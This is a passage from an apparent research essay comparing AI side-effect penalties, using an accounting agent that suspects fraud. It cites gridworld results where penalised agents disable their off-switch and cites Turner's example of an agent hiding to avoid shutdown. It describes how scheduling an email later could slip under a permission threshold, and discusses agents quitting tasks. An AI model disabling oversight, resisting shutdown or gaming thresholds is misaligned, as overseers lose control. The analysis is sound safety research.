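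The developer also left a serious gap in the list by omitting the possibility that the company will want the report held back. One goal favours filing and none opposes it, so filing a report that may be false scores 0, the same as declining. An agent with a threshold of 0.2 could therefore file without asking anyone. The reasoning behind AUP does not justify this, because the company may well turn out to want that.

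The tie between the regulator and the ledgers depends on another simplification. In the model, the agent can still file the report after deleting the ledgers, although the deletion was meant to prevent that. If the deletion blocked filing, it would rule out two goals and score 0.5. Relative reachability would then also rank it first, at 0.75, because only four of the 16 states would remain reachable.

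If the agent can restore the ledgers from a backup, AUP's error is smaller than relative reachability's. The deletion scores 0 under AUP, the same as telling the manager, whereas relative reachability without discounting ranks the deletion as milder than telling the manager.

AUP's scores also depend less on the order of the acts. Under relative reachability, a talk with the manager halves the score of whatever the agent does next. Under AUP with these goals, the talk changes nothing, and deleting the ledgers afterwards still scores 0.25. If the agent tells the regulator first, the scale falls from 4 to 3 and the deletion scores 0.33, so a serious act scores higher when it comes second. With the average that Krakovna and colleagues use, each of the two serious acts scores 0.25 in either order.

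Judging the goals only at the end leaves out a small effect of time. Suppose instead that each goal gives a reward of 1 after every step on which it holds, with a discount factor of 0.9. Telling the manager now rather than one step later brings one extra reward. The scale is 38, so this gain scores 1/38, or about 0.03. Telling the regulator gives up rewards with a discounted total of 10 and scores about 0.26. The ranking is nearly the same, but raising a concern no longer scores zero.

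Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to use the penalty of some mild action as the scale. To rank objections, that action could be a conversation with the manager, so that every act counts as some number of conversations. This fails with goals judged at the end, because the conversation has a penalty of zero. With goals that give reward at every step, telling the regulator counts as 10 conversations at a discount factor of 0.9 and as 100 at 0.99. Because this ratio changes tenfold with a technical setting, it can't measure how drastic the act is.

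A real agent would also be unsure what its actions had done. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to agents that can't observe the full state. The penalty compares the average value of each auxiliary function under the agent's beliefs before and after an act. If the accounting agent thinks a message has an 80% chance of reaching the regulator, the expected value of "regulator not told" falls from 1 to 0.2, and averaging the changes over the four goals gives a score of 0.2. With the same goals, however, Nayebi's one-step version also gives telling the manager a score of 0.25, because the conversation changes "manager aware" from 0 to 1 and the penalty measures how far each goal is met, not how far the agent could still meet it. To avoid penalizing the conversation, a designer would have to write the functions in terms of what the agent can still bring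 about.

Nayebi ranks this penalty fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above completing the task. An agent built this way shouldn't lie to the manager just because the lie would have less impact.

### Deriving a penalty from uncertainty about the goal

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) later asked whether a penalty of this kind follows from a more basic principle. They describe an agent that doesn't know its true goal but knows how probable each candidate is. At some random moment a person reveals the goal, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. Before that, the agent can learn nothing more about the goal, and its actions don't affect when the person reveals it.

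They proved that the best behaviour before the revelation balances two things. One is the reward the agent collects in the meantime, averaged over the candidate goals. The other is how well the agent will be able to pursue the true goal once it knows it, again averaged over the candidates. If the chance of revelation is the same number, p, at every step, the agent should act as if its reward were:

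reward(s) = average reward(s) − (p / (1 − p)) × the average, over candidate goals i, of [V_i(baseline) − V_i(s)]

It should also discount the future more steeply, by (1 − p)γ per step instead of γ. The baseline is the state the agent would have reached by the same time under a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing.

This has the same form as a task reward minus a side-effect penalty, and it explains what the penalty's weight might mean. The weight is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, if the chance of correction at each step is 10%, and 1 if the chance is 50%. The sooner the agent expects a correction, the more it should care about being ready for one. If no correction ever comes, the best the agent can do is maximise the average reward. Turner made a related point on AXRP when he agreed that AUP is more useful the more open the agent is to correction, because an agent that isn't open to correction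 would pursue a faulty goal indefinitely.

The derived penalty differs from AUP in two ways. It doesn't take absolute values, so a gain for one goal can cancel a loss for another. Its baseline also can't affect which policy is best, because the default policy's path doesn't depend on what the agent does, and so the baseline changes every policy's reward by the same amount. AUP instead compares each action with a no-op from the agent's current state. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing method, and that choosing a baseline and deciding how to count gains remains "more of an art than a science".

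The missing vertical bars do not change the end-judged scores in the accounting case, because no act there raises any attainable utility. The derivation is more useful there as a guide to choosing goals. The list should contain every goal the company might turn out to have, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 30% chance that the company would want the report held back, then filing it rules out goals with a combined weight of at least 0.3 and can no longer score 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are also hard to specify in practice.

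They also used their model to test AUP in Options and Damage. For each of 1,000 randomly drawn true goals, they revealed the goal at step 10 and measured how well the agent did before and after. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty for 78% of the goals. In Damage, it did better for only 49%, and the median difference was slightly below zero, although the average was positive. They don't know why the two worlds differ. When the true goal was to reach the square without the side effect, the AUP agent did far better in both worlds, but the researchers had designed AUP to pass that test. The results therefore give good support in Options, but only weak support in Damage, to the broader hope that protecting random goals protects whatever goal turns out to be correct.

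The model also leaves out the main benefit of raising a concern. In the accounting case, the agent tells the manager partly so that the manager will reconsider the instruction before anyone files the report. But an agent in the model can't make the correction happen sooner, so AUP gives telling the manager the same score as staying silent.

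## What an action is compared with, and why refusing usually scores zero

Silent refusal has scored zero in every calculation for the accounting case so far because an option's score is its distance from a baseline, and silent refusal was the baseline. With a different baseline, refusing can score as high as filing the report, and in some situations it should.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the situation when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step, then done nothing.

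The three baselines can give different scores for the same day. Suppose the manager privately doubts the report and will inform the regulator on Tuesday whatever the agent does. The agent raises its own concern with the manager on Monday and does nothing on Tuesday. By Tuesday evening, two of the four facts have changed, and only four of the 16 states are still reachable. Relative reachability gives a score of 0.75 against the starting state. The score is 0.25 against inaction, because the regulator would have heard anyway and only Monday's conversation counts. Tuesday's score is 0 against stepwise inaction, because the agent did nothing that day.

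Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline depends on an assumption about what people have already arranged well. The starting-state baseline suits a world that was in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline suits a world where the processes already under way lead to good outcomes, and the stepwise inaction baseline suits a world where people keep adjusting to what the agent does.

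Inaction also has an older and stricter meaning. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make that a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is what would probably have happened if the gas had blocked the signal. This isn't quite the same as an agent that is running but does nothing, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues note.

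Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that people would probably try to switch the AI on again. Similarly, a company without an accounting agent would have given the job to a clerk, who might have filed the report. In that case the baseline contains a filed report, so filing scores 0 and telling the regulator instead scores 0.25. Silent refusal scores 0 if only losses count, but 0.5 if gains count as well.

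### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show problems with the simpler baselines. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can reach any state that contains it. This counts as a loss when the baseline is the starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which the researchers call interference.

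In Vase, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase can count as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

The table shows which versions of the penalty led to the desired behaviour.

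| World and penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
| Sushi, attainable utility | no | yes | yes |
| Vase, relative reachability, losses only, no discounting | yes | yes | yes |
| Vase, relative reachability, other versions | yes | no | yes |
| Vase, attainable utility, losses only | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Vase, attainable utility, two-sided | yes | no | yes |

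The penalties themselves caused these failures. On a scale where 1 is the ideal behaviour and 0 the bad one, an agent with no penalty averaged 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. Badly chosen weights can't explain the failures, because the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best. Only the undiscounted version of relative reachability passes Vase under every baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

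Krakovna and colleagues found the same interference in their later work on future tasks. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi in every attempt. It never took the sushi when the researchers counted only tasks that would still be possible after inaction. With a neural network estimating the reward, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per attempt.

When an agent is only ranking its options, a bad incentive produces a bad ranking. Suppose again that the manager has decided to inform the regulator. Compared with the starting state, letting the manager's email go out scores 0.5 and intercepting it scores 0, so tampering with the manager's mail counts as milder than leaving it alone. As an example of offsetting, suppose a clean-up script is about to delete the ledgers and the agent moves them to safety. Under inaction the ledgers would be gone, so the two-sided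 version gives 0.5 for keeping them safe and 0 for deleting them after all. The losses-only version gives both 0. Stepwise inaction ranks the two options correctly, because deleting the ledgers once they are safe scores 0.5.

Chance makes both inaction baselines harder to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and still avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. Averaging the two cases doesn't help, because the agent needs to know which one it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent's action, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside simulations. An agent in an office, for example, can't replay the day to find out whether the manager would have written to the regulator if the agent had done nothing.

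### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction has its own flaw, which is that it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more, so no step is penalized. An accounting agent could exploit this flaw on Monday by scheduling an email to the regulator for Friday. None of the four facts changes on Monday, and on Friday the email goes out even if the agent does nothing.

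The usual fix is to compare two inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. One starts after the agent's action and the other starts from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later moments, with less weight on distant ones:

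rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^k × V(state after k steps of inaction from s)

V is the reachability of a state or the attainable utility of a goal. The penalty compares the rollout value after the action with the rollout value of the baseline.

The average makes the scheduled email score lower the later it is due. If the agent can cancel the email until it goes out, and reachability is undiscounted, an email due in n steps scores 0.5 × γ^n. At a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate email scores 0.5, one due in five steps about 0.30, and one due in 20 steps about 0.06. Some reduction is reasonable, because a delay leaves time to reconsider. But the regulator eventually learns the same thing, and an agent that must ask permission for actions scoring above 0.2 could avoid asking by picking a later date.

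Lindner and colleagues object to a different feature of rollouts, which is that they simulate the agent taking one action and then doing nothing. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout leaves out any planning for the landing. Lindner and colleagues would rather predict what the agent will actually do next. The two predictions can differ greatly when an action is safe only if the agent follows it through.

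### Undoing one's own effects

Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction gives an agent no reason to undo the effects of its own actions. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty, and closing it doesn't remove the earlier one. Inaction from the start does give the agent a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the agent never leaves home and the vase stays whole.

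*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted on LessWrong as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming version. A car accelerates along a straight road and will keep rolling toward a red light and a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. Under stepwise inaction, hitting the pedestrian is by then the default, so the agent may be penalized for braking.

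The accounting agent faces this problem if it schedules the email to the regulator and then finds the missing invoice that explains the figures. It should cancel the email. Compared with stepwise inaction, letting the email go out scores 0, and cancelling it scores 0, or 0.5 in the two-sided version. Compared with inaction from the start, letting it go out scores 0.5 and cancelling it scores 0.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind because the open door was only a means of getting to the store. Offsetting is bad when it undoes the purpose of the task, as putting the rescued vase back on the belt would. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing actions with inaction from the start, which permits both kinds of offsetting, and preventing the bad kind through the task reward. An agent that earns a reward for every step on which the vase is intact has no reason to put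 it back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for keeping its task finished. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it overlook the harm that work does. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph of the task instead, so that the agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a definite goal.

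The proposal has a more basic problem when it is used to rank objections. The ranking leaves out the task reward, so it has no way to distinguish good offsetting from bad. Whoever builds the ranking has to choose between a baseline that mishandles rescued ledgers and one that mishandles emails sent in error.

### The case for refusal as the mildest option

One can argue that refusing must be the mildest thing an agent can do, because refusing means doing nothing, doing nothing scores zero, and neither formula can give a negative score.

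In the four-fact case, a silent refusal counts as doing nothing, but the open refusal that Anthropic asks for is a message. Adding the fact "manager knows the agent has declined" gives 32 states. An agent that declines openly, without giving reasons, makes 16 of them unreachable and scores 0.5. If it also explains its suspicion, it changes two facts and scores 0.75. Silently deleting the ledgers still scores 0.5, so relative reachability rates an open refusal with reasons as more drastic than destroying the records.

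Attainable utility preservation avoids this with the four goals used earlier. The open refusal makes none of them unattainable, so it scores 0. But raising the concern and filing the report also score 0, so refusal only ties with them as the mildest action.

Doing nothing scores zero only because the measure is defined that way. Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction partly to ensure that not acting incurs no penalty. The no-op would score zero for a bookkeeping program, a surgical robot or an autopilot, whatever happened next. This is harmless in the formulas' intended use, which Naiff and Goel (2023) describe in *Low-impact agency* as an AI that achieves something while doing as little in the world as possible. Such an agent's work is measured up from zero. An agent that refuses achieves nothing, and its score of zero doesn't show whether refusing was wise.

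Two variants of the accounting case show how much this can matter. Both use relative reachability without discounting.

### A deadline that passes

In the first variant, the filing deadline passes at this step, so if the agent doesn't file now, nobody ever can. A full description of the state would have to include the time, so it is simpler to count the 16 final situations, which are the possible combinations of the four facts at the end.

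Before the step, all 16 are possible. Filing leaves the eight with a filed report, and doing nothing leaves the eight without one. If the agent spends the step telling somebody or deleting the ledgers, the deadline passes and only four remain.

| What the agent does | Final situations left | Score against inaction | Score against the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline silently | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
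| File | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tell the manager | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Tell the regulator | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Delete the ledgers | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Compared with inaction, filing is the most drastic option, twice as drastic as going to the regulator. Compared with the starting state, in the same office, it ties with silent refusal as the mildest.

The numbers in the inaction column would be the same whether the report was false, as the agent suspects, or accurate and necessary for the company to keep its licence. They may look better than the starting-state numbers in the first case, but in the second, an agent that declines to file does serious damage and still scores 0, because the deadline would also pass under inaction. The starting-state column does show that declining closes off as much as filing does, but it gives a quick word with the manager a higher score than either, only because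 the deadline passes during the conversation.

The deadline also changes the score under attainable utility preservation. With the four goals used earlier, the score for filing rises from 0 to 0.33, because filing keeps a goal attainable that silence would have ruled out, and the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

### Stopping halfway

In the second variant, the manager has told the agent to move the ledgers to a new server. The agent has copied them into temporary storage and erased the originals. If it stops before finishing, the temporary storage clears itself and the ledgers are lost. The agent now begins to suspect that the move is meant to hide the ledgers from an auditor, and it considers refusing to continue.

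| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction, losses only | Stepwise inaction, two-sided | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delete the ledgers on purpose | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finish the move | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Refusing to finish the move destroys the ledgers, so the stepwise inaction baseline already includes their loss. Refusing therefore scores 0, and so does deliberately deleting the ledgers, because it leaves the company in the same position. Finishing the move keeps eight more final situations possible. The losses-only version of relative reachability ignores that gain, so all three options tie at 0. The two-sided version counts the gain and ranks finishing as the most drastic option, although it is the only one that saves the ledgers. Attainable utility preservation, calculated with the four goals, also scores finishing higher, at 0.33 compared with 0 for refusing.

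Krakovna and colleagues describe the same defect using the example of an agent driving on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spilled the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Deliberate deletion in the accounting case escapes a penalty for the same reason, and it is considerably worse than spilling coffee.

Rollouts help a little, because the step that began the dangerous part of the move scores 0.5 if one compares only where the two rollouts end. A developer could then set a threshold that makes the agent ask before starting that part. But once the agent has started, stopping scores zero again.

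Using inaction from the start as the baseline gives the same scores here as using the starting state, because an agent that had never acted would have left the ledgers where they were. This holds only if the agent itself began the move. If a clerk had begun it and handed it over halfway, the inaction baseline would again contain destroyed ledgers. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that an agent may take over a car that a person is already driving, in which case even inaction from the start leads to a crash.

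### Choosing a different default

One reply is to replace the no-op with a fallback that is safe for the task. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. For the ledgers, it could be "finish any transfer under way, then stop". Finishing would then score 0 and stopping halfway 0.5, which correctly ranks finishing as better. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts can sometimes design such a policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard the general problem as unsolved.

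In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy on what normally happens and using it as the default. This would probably work for the ledgers, since a routine bookkeeping program finishes its transfers. But such a program also files its reports on time, so filing the suspect report would score 0, and declining to file it would count as a deviation once the deadline passed. For this agent, somebody who has thought about both tasks has to choose defaults that are safe for moving ledgers and for filing reports.

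Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out harms that the agent didn't cause. A commenter on Vika's post objected that letting someone die through inaction seems different from merely not being involved. Vika replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

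That reply is fair for an agent that was never deployed, but it doesn't defend stepwise inaction. If nobody had deployed the accounting agent and no clerk had taken on the job, the ledgers wouldn't have been put into temporary storage. By Vika's own standard, losing the ledgers is then part of the agent's impact, and stopping should score 0.5. The deadline is harder to score because the result depends on whether a clerk would have filed the report without the agent.

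Another reply is to use a no-op that the agent cannot choose. In the single-step version of Nayebi's proposal, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or shut down. The no-op appears only in the penalty, where it stands for a world that stays exactly as it is, so no real choice, including shutting down, scores zero by definition. If relative reachability uses this no-op, stopping halfway scores 0.5 and finishing scores 0. In the deadline variant, declining scores 0.5, the same as filing.

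Comparing outcomes with a frozen world again gives the agent a reason to interfere, because it is penalized for what other people do. In the frozen world, the customer hasn't eaten the sushi and the manager hasn't written to the regulator. In the comments, Turner makes a related point about comparing each outcome with the current state: an agent that is running now, and could avoid being switched off, would count its own shutdown as a very large change. Nayebi's agent is partly protected against this, because deferring to people and preserving the off switch both outrank the penalty. An agent that used the score alone would have no protection. Nayebi's multi-step version also lists a no-op among the actions an agent may actually take, but in an office, where deadlines pass and storage clears itself, no available action leaves the world unchanged.

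### Agents that may quit

Experiments with language-model agents give some idea of how often stopping is the safe choice. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios, with a language model simulating tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

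Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, one allowed it, and one required it whenever the agent lacked the information to act safely. Another model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Requiring agents to quit in such cases raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1%, and its score fell slightly. Merely allowing agents to quit had less effect, which the researchers attribute to a "compulsion to act".

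This is decent evidence that stopping is better than guessing when the danger lies in the next action. The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it looks, because the grading instructions gave an agent 2 out of 3 for helpfulness if it quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification. The agents also did more than stop. They had to explain why they were quitting, and in the Bitcoin example the agent asked the user which address was right. In the accounting case, that is closer to raising the concern than to declining silently.

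The scenarios also provide little evidence about tasks where stopping causes the harm, because the danger in them comes from acting on a bad guess. The strictest instructions told agents to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences from any action open to them, or if they didn't know enough to judge, but didn't tell them to consider the consequences of quitting. An accounting agent with the same instructions might be halfway through moving ledgers when it became unsure whether it should be hiding them from an auditor. It could then quit and explain why, but the ledgers would be lost.

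## Whether preventing a harm counts as impact

In the half-finished ledger transfer, completing the move scored 0 on the losses-only version of relative reachability and 0.5 on the two-sided version, although the agent saved the same ledgers either way. The difference comes from how the calculation compares the baseline value of each goal or state, V(b), with its current value, V(s):

losses-only: max(V(b) − V(s), 0)

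two-sided: |V(b) − V(s)|

The two versions score an act the same if it only takes abilities away, but differently if it prevents a loss the company was about to suffer. The choice between them therefore determines the score for a rescue, a warning or a blocked crime.

Suppose the manager is behind the fraud and is about to delete the ledgers, but the agent copies them to the company's archive first. Following Krakovna and colleagues, we average the changes over the goals, here the four used earlier (regulator not told, ledgers intact, report filed, manager aware). If the agent does nothing, intact ledgers become unattainable. The copy keeps them attainable, so it scores 0.25 on the two-sided version and 0 on the losses-only version. Deleting the ledgers on a day when they were safe also scores 0.25, so the two-sided version counts saving them as having the same impact as destroying them.

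### The off-switch

That seems a good reason to count only losses, but Turner and colleagues penalise gains too, because the designers also have to be able to correct the agent. They grant that this seems odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. But an agent that expects to be shut down could hide somewhere in the factory. It could then achieve far more for every auxiliary goal than it could when switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

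Turner first set out the argument in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, under the name TurnTrout. In one example, an agent stands in a row of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. There is a 95% chance that a person will try to switch the agent off, and it achieves nothing once it is off, so if it does nothing, it can expect 0.05 for each goal.

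| Action | Expected value of each goal | Losses only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the off-switch | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two-sided scores are Turner's before scaling, and they fit the aim of an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. The losses-only scores, which follow from the same values, assign disabling the switch the same impact as doing nothing and less impact than switching off voluntarily.

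The same difference appeared in Correction, Turner and colleagues' test world with an off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under full AUP but disabled it under relative reachability and the losses-only version of AUP, because avoiding shutdown reduced none of the auxiliary values. The losses-only version differed from full AUP only in ignoring gains, so ignoring gains must have caused the failure.

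Krakovna and colleagues got the same result in that world with inaction from the start as the baseline. Agents penalized using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. With the starting state as the baseline, none of their penalized agents disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent did disable it with a starting-state baseline.

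The evidence on gains is consistent, but it comes from one very small world. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't hold in an older test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the attempt continues. The result seems to depend on shutdown ending everything the agent could achieve.

They caution that penalising gains can impede desirable changes more than penalising losses does. Krakovna had already warned in the comments on Turner's post that penalising gains could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. One example was the off-switch, which might be a supervisor's signal that the agent should respect or merely an obstacle that it should remove. A two-sided penalty discourages disabling it in both cases, and the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from to behave correctly in both.

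### The disaster warning

Another reader of TurnTrout's post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it. A third extended this to natural disasters, objecting that if people would avert a disaster only after a warning, the warning changes as much as the disaster would, so the agent must not give the warning. The critic argued that, in general, an AUP agent is allowed to warn of a natural disaster only if it is also allowed to cause one, which is the kind of failure an impact penalty ought to prevent.

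A small calculation shows the symmetry. Suppose an agent has four auxiliary goals, three of which need a particular factory. In the first situation, a flood will destroy the factory unless the agent warns its owners. In the second, there is no flood, but the agent itself can destroy the factory.

| Situation | Goals attainable if the agent does nothing | Goals attainable if it acts | Losses only | Two-sided |
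|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of the flood | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Destroying a safe factory | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The warning scores even worse with the scale that Turner and colleagues adopted in 2019. That scale is 1 when the flood is coming and 4 when it isn't, so the warning scores 3 and destroying the factory still scores 0.75.

Turner first answered that saving humanity from a disaster is a high-impact act and not a job for a low-impact agent, which would be better used as a technical adviser that helps people design another system for the job. This answer fairly describes the penalty's purpose, but it means accepting that the agent may have to stay silent.

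Turner also denied that warning of a disaster and causing one must be allowed or forbidden together, for two reasons. First, people would probably switch off an agent that caused a disaster, and the prospect of shutdown adds to the penalty for causing one. Second, an agent whose task is to protect people from disasters would normally gain nothing by causing them. Turner expected AUP agents to prevent disasters that didn't threaten the agents themselves, provided that people switched an agent off for causing a disaster but not for failing to stop one.

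The critic replied that the threat of shutdown works only if people find out what the agent did, and that most machine-learning systems are very opaque. Turner thought the chance of getting caught would still be large enough to matter. The critic also rejected the argument based on the agent's task, because an impact penalty is meant for cases where the task unexpectedly rewards something crazy.

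The threat of shutdown breaks the tie, though not by much. If people are certain to switch the agent off for destroying the factory, the agent loses the fourth goal too, and the score for destroying it rises from 0.75 to 1. A threshold of 0.9 would then permit the warning and forbid the destruction. If there is only a 40% chance of shutdown, destroying the factory scores 0.85 and the same threshold permits both. If all four goals need the factory, both acts score 1 whatever people do. Turner's argument about the task doesn't apply to a ranking of objections, because such a ranking leaves out the task reward.

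Relying on shutdown also creates a problem for an agent that wants to object. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* pointed out that if most actions make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the agent may be unable to do anything useful. In the accounting case, a manager who is behind the fraud might well switch off an agent that raises its concern. If the chance of that is 50%, and the agent can't advance any goal once it is off, then raising the concern scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 for secretly deleting the ledgers.

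The critic's last point is harder to avoid, because it applies even when only losses count. People who can switch an agent off limit what it can achieve, so it can achieve less if it saves their lives than if it lets them die. If there is a 5% chance that the survivors will switch the agent off, rescuing them scores 0.05 on either version. The critic was thinking of something like a Californian earthquake that disrupts the engineers supervising the agent. Turner had been thinking of a remote, local disaster, and accepted the point for disasters on the scale the critic had in mind.

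Turner and the critic also disagreed about whether preventing a disaster can be distinguished from causing one without appealing to human values. The critic suggested that wanting to keep the world roughly as it used to be would be enough to distinguish them. Turner answered that someone would still have to decide what may change and who may change it. A comparison with the starting state would give the flood warning a score of 0, but the same comparison made agents take sushi away from customers.

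### The last chance to tell the regulator

The accounting agent faces a version of this problem when time is short. Suppose the regulator closes its review tonight, so the agent can inform it now or not at all. The developer has chosen two auxiliary goals, "regulator never told" and "regulator told in time".

If the agent says nothing, the first goal stays attainable and the second doesn't. If it informs the regulator, the reverse is true. Informing the regulator therefore loses one goal out of two, so the losses-only score is 0.5. It also gains the other goal, so the two-sided score is 1, the highest possible.

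A day earlier, the agent could have stayed silent and still told the regulator in time. Informing the regulator then would have ruled out one goal and gained nothing, so both versions would have scored it 0.5. Once the agent can no longer wait, the two-sided version doubles the score for the same message to 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent could send the message without permission on any earlier day but would have to ask on the last one. A developer would like the agent to try everything else first, and the two-sided version penalises it for doing so.

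Adding a third goal, intact ledgers, allows a comparison with the deletion.

| On the last day | Never told | Told in time | Ledgers intact | Losses only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inform the regulator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Delete the ledgers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The losses-only version gives the same score to informing the regulator and destroying the evidence. The two-sided version does worse, because it scores informing the regulator as twice as drastic as destroying the evidence.

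### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

A score that leaves out gains doesn't necessarily track harm. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system gets more reward for producing faster and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, measured against a plant that isn't running. It can choose among several chemical reactions. Some release toxic waste, and others release something harmless, such as oxygen.

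Suppose two reactions make a product at the same rate, but one releases one tonne of poison and the other releases ten tonnes of oxygen. A penalty on the amount released would favour the reaction that releases poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a high weight stops production altogether and a low one lets the system release toxic waste. Similarly, an accounting agent penalised for the amount of data it changes would receive a smaller penalty for deleting the one page that proves a fraud than for sending the regulator a thousand pages of accurate records.

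Lindner and colleagues also want to leave room for positive side effects. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage this. A losses-only score over suitable goals would at least not discourage it. Capturing the gas would score 0, the same as not capturing it, because the formula neither penalizes nor rewards improvements.

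Most of the difficulty is in choosing suitable goals. A tonne of oxygen is harmless because it doesn't interfere with anything people want, and a score can reflect this only if its goals do. Lindner and colleagues say that a designer using attainable utility preservation can express such values through the choice of goals, but that nobody knows how to specify them well enough for every situation.

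### Which version to use for ranking

The losses-only version is better for ranking interventions. Most interventions are attempts to prevent something, and a score that rises with the amount of harm prevented will rank the most useful warnings among the most drastic acts. Withholding a warning because of such a score would also be hard to justify to the people who needed it.

There is still a good argument for counting prevention as impact, because the agent only suspects fraud and its prediction of what would happen otherwise may be wrong. Suppose it stops the manager from deleting the ledgers by locking the manager out of the company's computers. With the four earlier goals, the losses-only version scores this 0, the same as silence, so an agent that wrongly believed it was stopping a crime could do it without asking anyone. The two-sided version scores it 0.25, which might make the agent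 stop and ask, but it gives the same score to copying the ledgers to the archive, which hardly anyone would call drastic. Adding the goal "the manager can use the computers" handles the lockout more precisely, because the losses-only version then scores the lockout 0.2 and the copying 0.

The off-switch is a harder case, because disabling it may take nothing away except other people's control over the agent. A developer who counts only losses therefore needs a separate rule against disabling it, such as the one in Nayebi's proposal.

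Turner's later review of the 2018 post calls power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed behaviour and suggests instead penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. A developer could apply this idea by counting gains only for a short list of goals about the agent's position, such as staying switched on or holding the payment passwords, and counting only losses for all other goals. The flood warning would then score 0, but the agent would still be penalised for disabling its off-switch.

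Nobody appears to have tested this mixture, and it would make mistakes of its own. For example, if the agent's server were in the factory, the flood warning would also keep the agent running, and the score would count that as a gain in power.

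## Whose abilities are measured when an agent informs other people

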